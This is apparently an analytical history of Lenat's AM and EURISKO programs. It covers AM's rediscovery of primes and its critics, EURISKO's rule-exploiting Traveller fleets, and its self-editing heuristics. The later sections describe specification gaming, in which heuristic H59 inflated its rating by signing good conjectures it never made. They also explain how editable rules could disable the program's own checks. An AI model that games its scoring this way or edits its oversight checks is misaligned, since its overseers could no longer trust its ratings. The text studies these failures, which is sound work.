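A number with exactly three divisors must be the square of a prime p, with divisors 1, p and p². AM had no proof of this, but it found that the square roots of the three-divisor numbers in its examples all had two divisors. It then raised its interest score for numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600, and the user typed an instruction to call these two-divisor numbers "Primes".

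AM next examined the ways of writing a number as a product. For 12 these are 12, 2 × 6, 3 × 4 and 2 × 2 × 3. It made 13 guesses from this one case and tested them on the other examples it had. One of the two that survived was that every number has a factoring into primes only. On checking further, AM found that each number had exactly one such factoring. This statement, from which AM excluded 0 and 1, is the fundamental theorem of arithmetic.

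AM applied the same procedure to addition and conjectured that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which Christian Goldbach had suggested in 1742. It printed a warning that the conjecture would be "cute but useless". When AM created the concept of primes, a heuristic had attached a note that conjectures linking them with multiplication or division would probably be useful, because primes came from divisors. Goldbach's conjecture is about addition instead. Lenat thought the prediction was correct, but the same note would have led AM to dismiss any conjecture about sums of primes.

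### Numbers with unusually many divisors

The heuristic for extreme cases also led AM to numbers with many divisors. No number has the most divisors, but some have more than every smaller number, starting with 1, 2, 4, 6, 12, 24, 36, 48, 60 and 120. AM proposed these "maximally divisible" numbers as worth investigating, and Lenat called them the major discovery that AM had motivated. He did not know that Srinivasa Ramanujan had published a long paper on them in 1915, under the name "highly composite numbers".

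In their prime factorisations, (exponent + 1) × log(prime) is about the same for every prime used. A divisor of 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ contains between zero and a factors of 2 and between zero and b factors of 3, so there are (a + 1)(b + 1) divisors. Each extra factor of 2 increases the count by a smaller proportion, and at some point a larger prime adds more divisors for the same increase in size. For example, 5,040 is 2⁴ × 3² × 5 × 7 and has 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 60 divisors, while 4,096, which is 2¹², has only 13. For 5,040, the values of (exponent + 1) × log(prime), using natural logarithms, are 3.5, 3.3, 3.2 and 3.9.

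AM supplied the concept and a reason to look at it, and Lenat worked out the mathematics. His appendix moves from products of 2s and 3s to the general case and includes a section on AM and Ramanujan. Lenat wrote that AM had found no mathematics new to humankind purely on its own, though it had inspired "a couple bits".

AM also reached familiar ideas by unusual routes. Mathematicians usually define prime pairs as primes that differ by 2. AM restricted addition to primes, searching for cases where p + q = r and all three are prime. Two odd primes have an even sum greater than 2, which cannot be prime, so p or q must be 2, and the other two numbers form a prime pair.

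### Trivial results and a stall

Much of what AM produced was wrong or trivial. Of its 13 guesses about factorings, 11 failed at once, and one of the other two was only that every number is a factoring of itself. In another trace, AM looked for interesting sets by requiring every pair of members to satisfy the same predicate. It tried three predicates ("always true", "always false" and "equal"), which produced all sets, the empty set, and sets with one member, respectively. AM had started with the concepts of a set and the empty set.

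AM also passed over good ideas. It defined partitions, the ways of splitting a number into a sum, but found nothing interesting about them, though mathematicians have studied them since Euler. Lenat called this a "crime of omission". AM turned instead to numbers that are the sum of two primes in only one way, and found no pattern there.

A run ended with about 300 concepts, so AM had added fewer than 200, including worthless ones like these. The thesis's abstract says it rediscovered "hundreds of common concepts", which seems too high unless Lenat was combining several runs.

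AM's results got worse as it moved away from sets. It defined exponentiation as repeated multiplication but found no properties of it and dropped it. It never mastered remainders, greatest common divisors or the relation "greater than", and Lenat wrote that this stopped its progress in number theory. Just before it proposed Goldbach's conjecture, it printed a warning that no task on the agenda had a score above 200. In 1976 Lenat blamed the heuristics. They were "compiled hindsight" from familiar subjects, and AM had difficulty making new ones for its new concepts.

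### Ritchie and Hanna's critique

The main attack on AM came eight years later. In *AM*, an article with the same short title as the thesis, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) called the program's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". The article's opening, which Partridge (1990) reprinted, also as *AM*, says that AI researchers often write a complicated program and publish its best output with a "theory" of how it works. The theory may not match the program in detail, and the researcher may play down or even conceal the difference. Readers accept the theory because the program is impressive, although the program may work for other reasons. Ritchie and Hanna argued that the published account of AM did not match the program, and that much of the result depended on a person's guidance and naming.

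The thesis gives some support to the first charge. It describes AM reaching the primes in more than one way. In the trace above, AM counts divisors, but elsewhere in the thesis it looks for numbers that can be factored in the fewest ways. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987), a second paper with that title, gives a third version, in which AM singled out factorings that were pairs. All three methods lead to the same numbers, but they require a program to do different things. The thesis also mentions heuristics that created new heuristics, which seems to conflict with its conclusion that AM was poor at this. A direct comparison with the program became possible only after others recovered its source code.

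Lenat also edited the printed trace. He touched up the wording, left out tasks he considered tangential or boring, and changed AM's "numbers whose divisors form a doubleton" to "numbers with 2 divisors". He disclosed each of these changes and included an unedited extract in an appendix.

There is less evidence that a person steered AM during its runs. Lenat wrote that AM made its main discoveries by itself while someone watched, and in the trace the user supplies names and asks one question but never redirects it. Lenat repeated one session with a user telling AM to keep studying the numbers that are the sum of two primes in only one way. AM then found that the odd ones are exactly the primes plus 2. The user clearly guided AM in this case, but the result is not one of those that made AM famous.

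Lenat could also have guided AM earlier, through his choice of heuristics. The thesis shows how to explain a discovery by working backward, from primes to divisors, from divisors to multiplication, and from there to union and equality. It suggests analysing many discoveries this way to collect heuristics, then running the heuristics forward. A program built like that might well retrace the path its author had in mind. Lenat foresaw this objection and wrote that he had not considered it fair to include guidance that applied in only one situation. He joked that he had "finely tuned" AM's design so that nobody could call its knowledge finely tuned. According to Haase (1987), however, AM used CANONIZE only once, for the step from collections to numbers, and everything it did in number theory depended on that step.

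The maximally divisible numbers are better evidence of a real surprise than the primes are, because Lenat could hardly have chosen his heuristics to lead to a concept he had never heard of.

Lenat gave the name "Numbers" to a class of collections of Ts in AM. Haase argued that in doing so Lenat supplied the connection between these tokens and the idea of quantity, though he conceded that one could dismiss this as "merely a philosophical complaint". The name was not arbitrary, because joining and copying the collections does obey the laws of arithmetic, but it affected how people judged AM. "Goldbach's conjecture" sounds much more impressive than a remark about the values for which a relation called Prime-add is defined, and a reader who sees only the concepts with famous names will think AM's results were better than they were overall.

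### Why small edits to Lisp worked

The journal printed Lenat and Brown's reply, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, directly after the critique. In it, they mostly offered a new explanation of AM's success. According to Haase's (1986) summary, they argued that because Lisp has its roots in mathematics, a small change to the Lisp definition of a simple function usually produces a small and meaningful change in the mathematics. This led them to ask "where the meaning really resides" in concepts that a program discovers.

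Lenat had illustrated the point in *EURISKO*, a 1983 paper about AM's successor, with the concept of a set of sets. Its definition is a test that a thing s either passes or fails:

`(λ (s) (AND (Apply* (Defn Set) s) (EVERY s (Defn Set))))`

The first condition applies the definition of a set to s, and the second applies it to every member of s. To generalize this concept, AM could replace Set with List in both places:

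`(λ (s) (AND (Apply* (Defn List) s) (EVERY s (Defn List))))`

The new test accepts lists of lists. AM did not check whether this was a sensible concept. It treated the code as defining something similar to the old concept but more general, created a record for it, and might later search for examples. Other small edits to the same line also produce sensible tests.

| Edit | What passes the new test |
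|---|---|
| Replace only the first Set with List | Lists of sets |
| Replace only the second Set with List | Sets of lists |
| Delete the second condition | All sets |
| Change EVERY to SOME | Sets with at least one set among their members |

Changing one of the 64 instructions in Friedberg's machine usually either did nothing or ruined the program. AM also changed code without regard to its meaning, but in a notation where most small changes to a good definition produced another good definition. Lenat concluded that AM had been exploring small Lisp programs rather than mathematical concepts, and that its success looked "much more like a fluke". He also thought its discovery of arithmetic had little significance, because AM already had the concept of a bag, a collection that can contain the same thing more than once, and bags are the natural way to represent numbers.

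This also explains why AM stalled. AM built new definitions out of old ones, so its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and its edits then seldom produced anything useful. If each position in a definition can hold any of ten pieces, there are 1,000 possible definitions of three pieces and 10³⁰ of thirty. A program that edits blindly has a fair chance of finding a useful definition among the 1,000 but almost none among the 10³⁰.

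Lenat admitted that his argument was circular, since he had drawn his criteria for a suitable subject from the programs he was using them to explain. His attempts to apply the method to heuristics are a better test. Some heuristics had conditions and actions more than a page of Lisp long, and editing them gave terrible results "time after time". When he later broke them into pieces of about three lines for EURISKO, the edits began to work again. This suggests that short definitions mattered at least as much as any special tie between Lisp and mathematics, although he had also designed the new pieces to suit the edits.

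This explanation makes it easier to believe that AM could reach arithmetic without constant help from a person, but it is also a substantial concession to Ritchie and Hanna. In his thesis, Lenat had given most of the credit to the heuristics, and by 1983 he was giving much of it to the notation. The theory published with the program had left out one of the main reasons it worked, and Ritchie and Hanna had complained about this kind of mismatch.

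### What Haase learned by rebuilding AM

The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told an AI mailing list that AM was a success because of its novel behaviour but a "methodological failure" because nobody had followed it up to find out why it succeeded and failed. This criticism is too harsh on Lenat, who spent years on that question. Haase thought it unusual for an AI researcher to return to an old program.

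Haase did the kind of study Dietterich wanted. He worked from published reports, conversations with Lenat and some hours using EURISKO, and the first version of his program, Cyrano, reproduced about half of AM's reported performance. This shows that much of what Lenat reported could come from the methods he described. The other half remains unexplained, because Haase did not say which results were missing or whether they were missing because of his program or Lenat's account.

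Haase judged the Lisp explanation correct but incomplete. Multiplication, which AM reached in its 57th task, was only one edit away from the starting concepts, and the operation that lists a number's divisors was five edits away. An exhaustive search would eventually have found both, since combining 115 concepts two at a time gives only 13,225 ordered pairs. He was more impressed that AM had defined numbers and primes along the way, because these concepts gave it a basis for selecting multiplication and divisors from everything else it could have produced.

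A program can keep making discoveries in this way only if it can build new concepts from the ones it has already created. Haase called this closing the cycle of discovery. AM could do it with a heuristic for overlapping concepts. If some but not most examples of one concept were also examples of another, AM created a concept for the overlap, and it could then apply the same heuristic to that new concept.

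CANONIZE did not, because it recognized only a few ways in which lists can differ, such as the order or identity of their elements. Once it had turned every element into a T, it had no such differences left to remove. AM also never recorded that "same size" sorts all lists into classes, so no other heuristic could build on that fact.

This may help explain why AM made no progress with remainders. Sorting numbers by their remainder after division by 3 puts 1, 4 and 7 in one class and 2, 5 and 8 in another, much as "same size" sorts lists. CANONIZE could not have used this relation, because the relation does not depend on the order or identity of the elements in a list. Haase redesigned the operation for Cyrano so that it produced the classes themselves. In 1987 he expected Cyrano to find arithmetic with remainders this way eventually, but it had not yet done so.

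## EURISKO's war-game fleets: winning through gaps in the rules

Lenat began work on EURISKO in 1976, hoping that it would discover the new heuristics AM had lacked. Its best-known results came from a war game. Lenat won the game's national tournament in 1981 and 1982 with fleets that he and the program had designed together, and both fleets relied on gaps in the rules.

### Heuristics as ordinary records

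EURISKO stored each concept as a unit, a record with named fields called slots. The unit for the energy gun, a weapon in the war game, had about twenty slots. Some described the gun, such as the kinds of weapon it belonged to, and others described the record itself, such as who had created it and when. Two slots held ratings from 0 to 1,000. Worth rated how useful energy guns were on a ship, and it fell from 500 to 100 as ships that carried them lost simulated battles. MyWorth rated how useful the unit had been to the program, and it fell from 500 to 400 after EURISKO spent time comparing energy guns with other weapons and gained little from it.

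AM could run its heuristics but could not inspect them. *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1982) explains that in EURISKO each heuristic was also a unit, with its conditions, actions and rating in separate slots. One heuristic lowered the Worth of anything whose results had always been numerous and worthless. It could demote a mathematical operation, another heuristic or, in principle, itself. EURISKO could therefore modify its own rules. The ratings could be wrong, and one heuristic rose almost to the top by crediting itself with discoveries it had not made. Lenat also stored the control code as units so that the program could rewrite it, but he reported that this always resulted in bugs.

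AM had a single agenda of tasks, while EURISKO had one for each broad topic, such as games or number theory, so that it would not abandon a topic as soon as results became scarce. It picked a topic, then the highest-rated task on that topic's agenda, then the heuristics that might help with the task. In one run it gave the war game its own agenda. Days later, as it ran out of things to try, it merged that agenda back into the general games agenda.

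### A fleet for a trillion credits

The war game was part of Traveller, a science-fiction game published by Game Designers' Workshop. In its Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, each player had a budget of a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships. The rules filled three booklets totalling about 200 pages. A player first designed individual ships, trading off armour, engines, fuel, weapons and computers. More armour, for example, protected a ship but made it more expensive, heavier and less agile, and so easier to hit. The player then combined the ships into a fleet that had to meet further conditions, such as being able to refuel.

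Players had little to decide once a battle began. They chose which ships to put in the front line, which to hold in reserve and which targets to attack, but the designs of the two fleets usually determined the result. This suited EURISKO, which could design ships but had no great skill at tactics.

Lenat counted about 50 design choices per ship, each with about ten options, which gives 10⁵⁰ possible designs for a single ship. That is far more than Minsky's figure for the whole of checkers, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships. The game's designers had looked for the best fleet using linear programming, a mathematical method for choosing the best mix under fixed constraints, and arrived at about 20 "behemoths". Lenat started EURISKO with a similar fleet of 20 large, fairly fast ships with moderate armour, each with one huge gun and some small weapons.

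### Learning from simulated battles

Lenat added 146 units by hand to describe the game to EURISKO. One of them represented playing a fleet battle, and it had no examples. A general heuristic therefore added a task to the games agenda to find some, much as AM had searched for examples of equal sets. An example of a battle required two fleets and a fight, so this task started the whole search.

EURISKO altered a fleet, discarded the result if it broke the game's rules, and otherwise tested it in a simulated battle that took between 2 and 30 minutes. It then listed the differences between the winner and the loser and proposed several design rules, any one of which would have favoured the winner. If the winning fleet had both more ships and thicker armour, for example, "build more ships" and "use more armour" would explain the result equally well. EURISKO first checked these design rules against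 its records of earlier battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one and broke the others, and had them fight. This was a much better approach to credit assignment than Friedberg's, because the program ran experiments to separate the possible causes.

Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. EURISKO then kept the rules behind all three at a lower Worth and tried a very different fleet, in case it had got stuck at a point that no small change could improve.

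The alterations were random at first. The program soon found that more ships, smaller ships and more armour were all improvements, and it used these findings to choose its next alterations. Agility fell as the armour got thicker, and large numbers of small missile weapons gradually replaced the huge guns.

EURISKO also reached one correct rule by mistaken reasoning. Energy guns did badly because a ship could carry enough armour to stop them completely, and after many simulations almost every ship did. But energy guns also could not hit anything at long range, and from this EURISKO concluded that a weapon that cannot hit at one range is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat thought this was good advice anyway. Either weakness could equally explain the losses, so the program would have needed a weapon with only one of them to tell which was responsible.

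The most general rule from the search was that the right decision in designing a fleet is almost always nearly, but not quite, extreme. The final fleet had 96 ships out of a possible 100. Its main ships had an agility of 2, slightly above the minimum, and one weapon of each small type other than missiles, instead of none or many. EURISKO had looked at extremes from the beginning. *Nature of Heuristics II* (Lenat, 1983) traces this to the heuristic for extreme cases that had led AM to the prime numbers. The new rule doesn't indicate which extreme to approach, so it could hardly have produced a fleet without the simulated battles.

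### The lifeboat and the ship that could hit it

The strangest ships in the fleet came from accidents. In one simulated battle, an otherwise awful fleet lost everything except an unarmoured lifeboat. The lifeboat was so small and agile that the enemy's weapons could not hit it, so the battle could not end. EURISKO made it a rule to include such a ship in the fleet.

A general heuristic then led the program to look for something that could destroy a lifeboat, in case an opponent had one too. It eventually found a ship with no armour, the slowest possible engines, the largest possible guidance computer and a single enormous particle accelerator. Players seldom used accelerators, because the broad beam glanced off heavy armour, but the weapon was very easy to aim. Any normal warship would have destroyed this ship quickly.

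The game's magazine printed the winning fleet in 1981. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a post by collins355 on a players' forum, reproduces the listing with notes on what each class was for.

| Class | Ships | Tons each | Agility | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | 2 | Main line, with thick armour and many small missile batteries |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | 4 | Tankers |
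| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | 0 | Carry a large gun for destroying big ships |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | 0 | Destroy lifeboats |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | 6 | Lifeboats |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | 0 | Unclear |

Most of these are large ships, although some later accounts describe a swarm of tiny boats. Nobody has explained the Bee, but in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, another forum discussion, one player suggests that it was simply the best use EURISKO found for the last 0.04 percent of the budget.

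The printed prices add up to 1.23 trillion credits, well over the limit. But a reconstruction of the main class in the same discussion takes a fifth off the price of each ship and adds a separate cost for the class, equal to 21 percent of the price of one ship. Doing the same for all six classes gives about 999 billion credits. A total so close to the limit suggests that the listing is accurate and complete.

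The listing doesn't fully match Lenat's account. He described one purely defensive ship with no weapons, but the listing has seven lifeboats, each with a missile battery.

### Why 96 weak ships beat 20 strong ones

Most of EURISKO's opponents in 1981 brought about 20 ships, each with a huge gun, little armour and fairly high agility. Lenat described how a battle against such a fleet typically went.

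| Exchange of fire | Enemy ships left | EURISKO's ships left |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first | 20 | 96 |
| After the first | 15 | 81 |
| After the second | 11 | 70 |
| After the fourth | 1 | 46 |
| After the fifth | 0 | Not recorded |

Each enemy ship was far more dangerous than each of EURISKO's. In the first exchange, the enemy's 20 ships sank 15, while EURISKO's 96 ships sank only 5. But those losses were 25 percent of the enemy fleet and only 16 percent of EURISKO's. In the second exchange, the enemy lost 4 of its remaining 15 ships, or 27 percent, and EURISKO lost 11 of 81, or 14 percent. The enemy lost despite having more effective ships because its firepower was shrinking about twice as fast.

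Besides armour, nearly all of the main ships had a single laser among their 50 or so weapon batteries, and Lenat wrote that its only purpose was to absorb damage. Players were still working this out in 1995, when Munn, Clark and colleagues discussed the listing by email in *HG Starships*. One called the energy weapons relatively useless. Another suspected that they served as armour, because the rules let the defender choose which weapon of a given category a hit destroyed. A cheap laser could therefore take the damage in place of a more useful weapon.

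The rule for casualties left a similar gap. A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100, and 82 became 10. A ship that needed 99 people and carried 99 or 100 would have only 10 left after the first hit. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough, and only the second left 10.

This trick is hard to find in the surviving listing. The main class has a crew of 131, and no class is listed with 101, though the Cisor's figure is missing. Lenat may have been describing the Cisor, or a design that did not make the final fleet.

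Two other tactics came from a heuristic for treating two similar things as one. In arithmetic, it turns x + y into x + x, which is doubling, and x × y into x × x, which is squaring. Applied to a fighter and the carrier that brings it to the battle, it produced a fighter with just enough travelling and launching equipment to get there without a carrier. These fighters dropped the equipment once they were under way. EURISKO came across the idea more or less by accident and failed to rate it highly. The same heuristic suggested using warships as the fleet's fuel tankers. Tankers waited behind the front line, and the rules let ships change places, so a fresh warship could replace a damaged one.

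### The first tournament

The tournament, a six-round knockout with no practice games, took place in San Mateo, California, over the July 4 weekend of 1981. Lenat later told the journalist George Johnson that he had never played the game before and didn't think he had even watched anyone play it. Most battles in the tournament took two to four hours, but Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that most of Lenat's opponents surrendered after the first few minutes. The second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot.

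The opposing fleet in the final was more like EURISKO's, with heavy armour, low agility and few large weapons, but it had no fast ships and nothing that could hit one. Lenat pointed out that if he started to lose, he could leave only the lifeboat in the front line, withdraw everything else for repairs, and in effect start the battle again as often as he liked. His opponent did a few calculations and surrendered before the lifeboat went into battle.

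A fleet built this way would have done badly in a longer contest. A player in the 1995 discussion noticed that none of the ships could travel between stars without external fuel tanks. An enemy could shoot off the tanks, withdraw, and wait 30 days for the fleet to run out of fuel. This did not matter in a tournament where every battle was separate and the winner's fleet came back fully repaired.

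### New rules and a different fleet

The organizers, unhappy that such a bizarre fleet had won, changed the rules. They prohibited repairs, which made an unhittable ship nearly worthless. They also banned the fighters that carried themselves and made it slower for ships to change places. Lenat told Johnson that the final version came out only a week or so before the 1982 tournament, too late to develop a winning fleet from scratch.

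Many of EURISKO's best designs and specific design rules were now illegal or useless, but most of its general heuristics about the game still held. Using the "nearly extreme" rule, it quickly designed a ship with massive weapons and practically no defence. Most of the new fleet was very fast and had no armour, the reverse of the year before. It still had no large weapons, although the new rules had made them much cheaper. Experienced players jeered at the fleet, as they had at the first one, but it won. The opponent in the final again resigned without firing a shot, this time because of the heavily armed ships.

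The heuristic recommended nearly extreme solutions, but an unarmoured fleet is fully extreme, so the heuristic was a looser guide than its wording suggests. Still, the second win shows that EURISKO had stored something more useful than one good fleet.

According to Lenat, the rule changes opened more gaps than they closed. One gap let a damaged ship fire on itself and sink, so that it would not lower the whole fleet's agility. The claims about 1982 are much harder to check than those about 1981. A player who posts as petedavies had the 1981 listing but was still asking other players what was in the 1982 fleet.

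In a paper he revised in October 1982, Lenat was looking forward to the next tournament, which would ban detachable fuel tanks and force a complete redesign. He never entered it. He told Johnson that the organizers had said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won again.

### Loopholes and naval insight

Lenat wrote that EURISKO had found "anomalies" and "unrealistic loopholes", and that few of its findings would apply to real ships. He did not claim that it had learned anything about naval warfare. His goal was to win the tournament, so he did not consider this a failure.

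Lenat thought the unreality of the rules had helped. A hundred pages of rules cannot describe the world completely, and most players filled the gaps with what they knew about real fleets, so they built the kind of reasonable fleets the game's designers had expected. EURISKO had no common sense about ships, so it had few preconceptions about what a good one looked like. Where a person reading the casualty rule would think of wounded sailors, the program had only a formula that gives very different results for 100 and 101.

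Whether EURISKO's fleets count as specification gaming depends on whose intentions matter. They do from the point of view of the game's designers, who wanted plausible fleets. Lenat wanted to win under the printed rules, so for him the fleets were an unforeseen success. He would have had to judge them very differently if he had been using the game as a model for designing real warships.

### Sixty percent Lenat, forty percent EURISKO

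Lenat usually ran the program overnight on one or more Xerox machines and reviewed the results each morning, after about 12 hours of computing. He deleted heuristics that he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded those that he "understood and liked". He therefore gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40 percent, and added that neither could have won alone. In his view, every original ship design and design rule came from EURISKO, which usually also detected that it was important. Lenat picked out the important ones it had missed, and caught errors that EURISKO would have taken a long time to correct by itself.

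The total had reached 1,300 hours of computing by the time of the 1983 paper. This probably includes the work on the second fleet, because the unit for the energy gun dates from 4 June 1981, a month before the first tournament, and one machine running day and night would have managed only about 720 hours in that time. Johnson says about 10,000 simulated battles went into the first fleet. On a single machine, that would allow just over four minutes per battle, which is possible but near the low end of Lenat's range.

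The 60/40 split is a judgement rather than a measurement. Lenat's morning reviews made his taste part of the program's evaluation function, and he did not report a run without them. The fleet that came second in 1981 was similar to EURISKO's, though less extreme, which is some evidence that people could see the value of heavy armour and small weapons without the program. The lifeboat, which decided the final, is a better example of the program's contribution.

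It is also unclear how much of that contribution came from EURISKO's heuristics. A much simpler program that altered fleets at random and kept the winners might have found many of the same gaps, given the same simulator and running time. In another EURISKO task, a simulation of evolving animals, Lenat found that the animals hardly improved when mutations were random but improved quickly when heuristics guided them. This makes it plausible that the heuristics mattered for the fleets too, but he reported no such comparison for Traveller. One may still be possible, because White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that some of the files found in a public archive are related to the game.

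## EURISKO's own rules: a heuristic that took credit and one that condemned its own kind

EURISKO could apply its heuristics to one another as readily as to warships, because each heuristic was a unit like any other. According to *The Nature of Heuristics*, by 1982 EURISKO had produced over 300 heuristics about heuristics, while people had added 25 by hand. Some of EURISKO's new heuristics did things Lenat had not asked for or foreseen.

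### How one heuristic could edit another

*Starting EURISKO* (Lenat, 1981) includes the log of a run on 20 March 1981 that shows the editing step by step. It begins with H1, a heuristic that looks for procedures that occasionally succeed but often fail, and proposes more specialized versions of them. H1 first checks whether a procedure has any recorded results, a quick test that rules out most cases. For the rest, a slower test checks whether some, but fewer than a fifth, of those results have a high Worth.

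H1's own record passed both tests, so H1 proposed specializing itself. Other heuristics then picked slots of H1 at random, and EURISKO changed their contents and saved each result as a new unit, named H1-1, H1-2 and so on.

Each task in the log has a tag listing the heuristics behind it. Units had a similar record, a slot called MyCreator, which named the person or heuristic that made them. Johnson reports that these slots all contained Lenat's name at first, but that more and more of them came to contain a heuristic's name.

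EURISKO used such records to judge its heuristics. One rule in the log runs after any task that has produced new units. It looks up the units' creators and picks out those whose results have never been useful. If one of these creators has a Worth of 175 or less, the rule runs a set of "hindsight" rules on it and then deletes it. A heuristic's survival could therefore depend on which units listed it as their creator, and the names were ordinary text that other heuristics could edit.

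### H59 and the discoverers' list

H59 was one of the first heuristics EURISKO created. Lenat recalled that it quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum, and that nobody could see why at first. After watching it closely, the researchers found that whenever EURISKO made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

H59 had no part in making these conjectures. But EURISKO evidently rated a heuristic by the discoveries credited to it, and a heuristic that adds its name only to successes has a perfect record. Lenat did not publish the scoring formula, so the numbers in the following example are invented. Heuristics A, B and C each make ten conjectures, and ten of the thirty succeed. Heuristic Z makes no conjectures but adds its name to the ten successful ones.

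| Heuristic | Conjectures signed | Good ones | Worth as 1,000 × success rate | Worth if 100 points per good conjecture are split among its signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 500 | 250 |
| B | 10 | 3 | 300 | 150 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 200 | 100 |
| Z | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 500 |

Under the success rate, Z gets the highest possible score and the others' scores don't fall, so their ratings would not reveal Z. If the points are split, which looks stricter, Z still gets as many as the other three combined, and each of them gets half of what it would have had without Z.

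A fairer score would measure what is lost when each heuristic is removed. Removing A would eliminate five good conjectures, and removing Z would eliminate none. This would take more computation, because EURISKO would have to repeat its work with each heuristic removed in turn. Friedberg's machine had a milder version of the problem, because an instruction that did nothing still received credit when its program succeeded. But that instruction also shared the blame when the program failed, whereas H59 added its name to conjectures only after EURISKO had rated them highly.

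Lenat described the episode in a few sentences and printed neither the code of H59 nor a record of its run. He did not say which heuristic it came from, how many conjectures it put its name on, or whether its inflated Worth led EURISKO into bad decisions. It could have, because EURISKO preferred heuristics with a higher Worth, other things being equal, and in the log H1 rates each task it proposes by averaging its own Worth with that of the concept involved.

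The log suggests how such a heuristic might arise. In task 153, a random edit to H1 changed the name in the tag that it attached to new tasks. The resulting copy, H1-11, credited its tasks to another copy, H1-2. About 200 tasks later, a task appears under the name H1-2 that, judging by the numbering, H1-11 had proposed. H59 may have started as a similar error in a rule that recorded the discoverers of good conjectures, if an edit replaced the discoverer's name with the rule's own. This is a guess, but the log contains edits of that kind. Unlike H1-11's error, this one would have raised the rule's own score.

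### A layer that the rules could not change

Lenat found this kind of trick particularly difficult to prevent. In EURISKO, a rule that deleted the names of heuristics that took no part in a discovery would itself have been a unit that other heuristics could edit, demote or delete. A check in the underlying code was no safer, because the rules had full access to that code too.

Many of EURISKO's edits were random, and one of them might disable the check by accident. Heuristics that put their own names on other heuristics' discoveries would then get higher ratings than before, so nothing in the ratings would count against the edit.

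Lenat eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify, but he did not say what it contained. To prevent false credit, this layer would have to protect the scoring formula and also either control what could write to the list of discoverers or check the names against a record that the rules could not alter. Even a correct formula gives a wrong answer if the rules can write anything in that list.

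This was a retreat from the original design. Russell Greiner, who helped build the language in which Lenat wrote EURISKO, described that design in an unsubmitted paper, *Overview of EURISKO* (1981). He called essentially everything in the program explicit and easy to modify, and explained that the same functions could edit both the program's own parts and its facts about a subject. Users were still making almost all the significant changes, but he expected EURISKO to start improving itself soon. Samuel's checkers program needed no such retreat, because its learning procedure could never change the term for piece advantage.

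### Whether H59 cheated

Lenat wrote of "finessing" the evaluation mechanism, and he put the word "bug" in quotation marks. A person who cheats knows a rule and chooses to break it. H59 was a condition and an action, and nothing in Lenat's description suggests that it contained any representation of the scoring system or any wish to score well. As far as he reported, it also broke no rule, because EURISKO had none about who could sign a conjecture. It looks cunning because it signed only good conjectures, which a person would do knowingly.

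There is a slightly better case for calling EURISKO as a whole a cheat than for calling H59 one. The program kept producing variants and favoured those with high ratings, however they had got them. Lenat called H59's trick "generic", which suggests that blocking one version would have left others open, so he was in much the same position as someone dealing with a cheat. But selection by score can keep producing such tricks without any part of the program understanding what it is doing.

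"Specification gaming" is the better description because it doesn't depend on motives. EURISKO scored heuristics by counting their names on good conjectures, but Lenat wanted heuristics that helped produce those conjectures. Minsky had imagined something similar in 1961, a unit that learned to issue its own rewards.

### The heuristic that included itself

Another heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and that EURISKO should eliminate them. Lenat described it as part of a "daring but ill-advised" experiment that the program was conducting. EURISKO had also made this heuristic, which was among the first to be eliminated.

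The conclusion had some basis. Lenat had included slots such as MyCreator partly so that EURISKO could find patterns in what a particular person or heuristic had produced. For years most of the heuristics it made were useless or harmful, so a rule against all of them would usually have been right. It was still a bad rule, because a program meant to discover heuristics has to keep the few good ones.

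The heuristic applied to everything the program had made, including itself, so EURISKO could follow its recommendation and delete it without paradox. Only the timing was lucky, because a program that deletes 100 machine-made heuristics in random order, including this one, will delete about 50 others first on average. Deleting this one then stops the process but doesn't restore the others.

Lenat wrote that the heuristic was "one of the first" EURISKO deleted, so the program may already have deleted others. He did not say what evidence the heuristic was based on or whether EURISKO could have produced it again. The protected layer might not have helped, since a program that manages its own heuristics must be able to delete them.

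### What EURISKO learned from a bad edit

H12 is less famous than either of these, but Lenat explained it more fully. EURISKO had used H12 many times, and another heuristic advised generalizing any operation with a long record of success. EURISKO therefore generalized H12 by changing the main connective in its quick test from AND to OR, and saved the result as a new heuristic.

The edit made the quick test much easier to pass. For example, if the test had been "the concept is a function and has known examples", it would now accept anything that was a function or had known examples. But the slower test had not changed and rejected all the additional cases, so the new heuristic was no more useful than H12. Its quick test also took about as long to run as the old one.

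EURISKO deleted the new heuristic and wrote several rules that would have prevented it. They included rules against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, against generalizing a heuristic's quick test, and against changing the main connective in any slot. EURISKO treated the rules as probably wrong or too extreme, gave each only some chance of being followed, and recorded how they performed. The rule about AND and OR eventually became permanent, as did a variant of the one about quick tests.

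This is a sensible way to handle credit assignment, because one failure is consistent with many explanations and EURISKO kept several until it had more evidence, as it did with the design rules from its simulated battles. The episode is also the paper's clearest case of the program doing what Lenat had built it to do, because it changed its rules about changing rules and Lenat thought the results worth keeping.

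EURISKO also made a distinction that Lenat had deliberately left out. He saw no need to separate metarules, which operate on other rules, from ordinary ones, because the same heuristic could often serve as both. EURISKO defined metarules as a class, mainly because a heuristic for treating two things as one had led it to examine rules that apply to rules. It kept the class after detecting that such rules took much longer to run on other rules than on ordinary concepts. Lenat admitted that the reason was clear in hindsight. The program can test a new concept by examining one thing, but to test a new heuristic, it may have to create and examine a dozen concepts.

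### Edits to Lisp and to the program itself

Lenat also gave EURISKO units for about 200 common functions of Interlisp, the version of Lisp it ran in. One of these functions, EQ, tests whether two items are the same object in memory. Another, EQUAL, also returns true for separate objects with the same contents. For example, two separately built copies of the list (A B) are EQUAL but not EQ.

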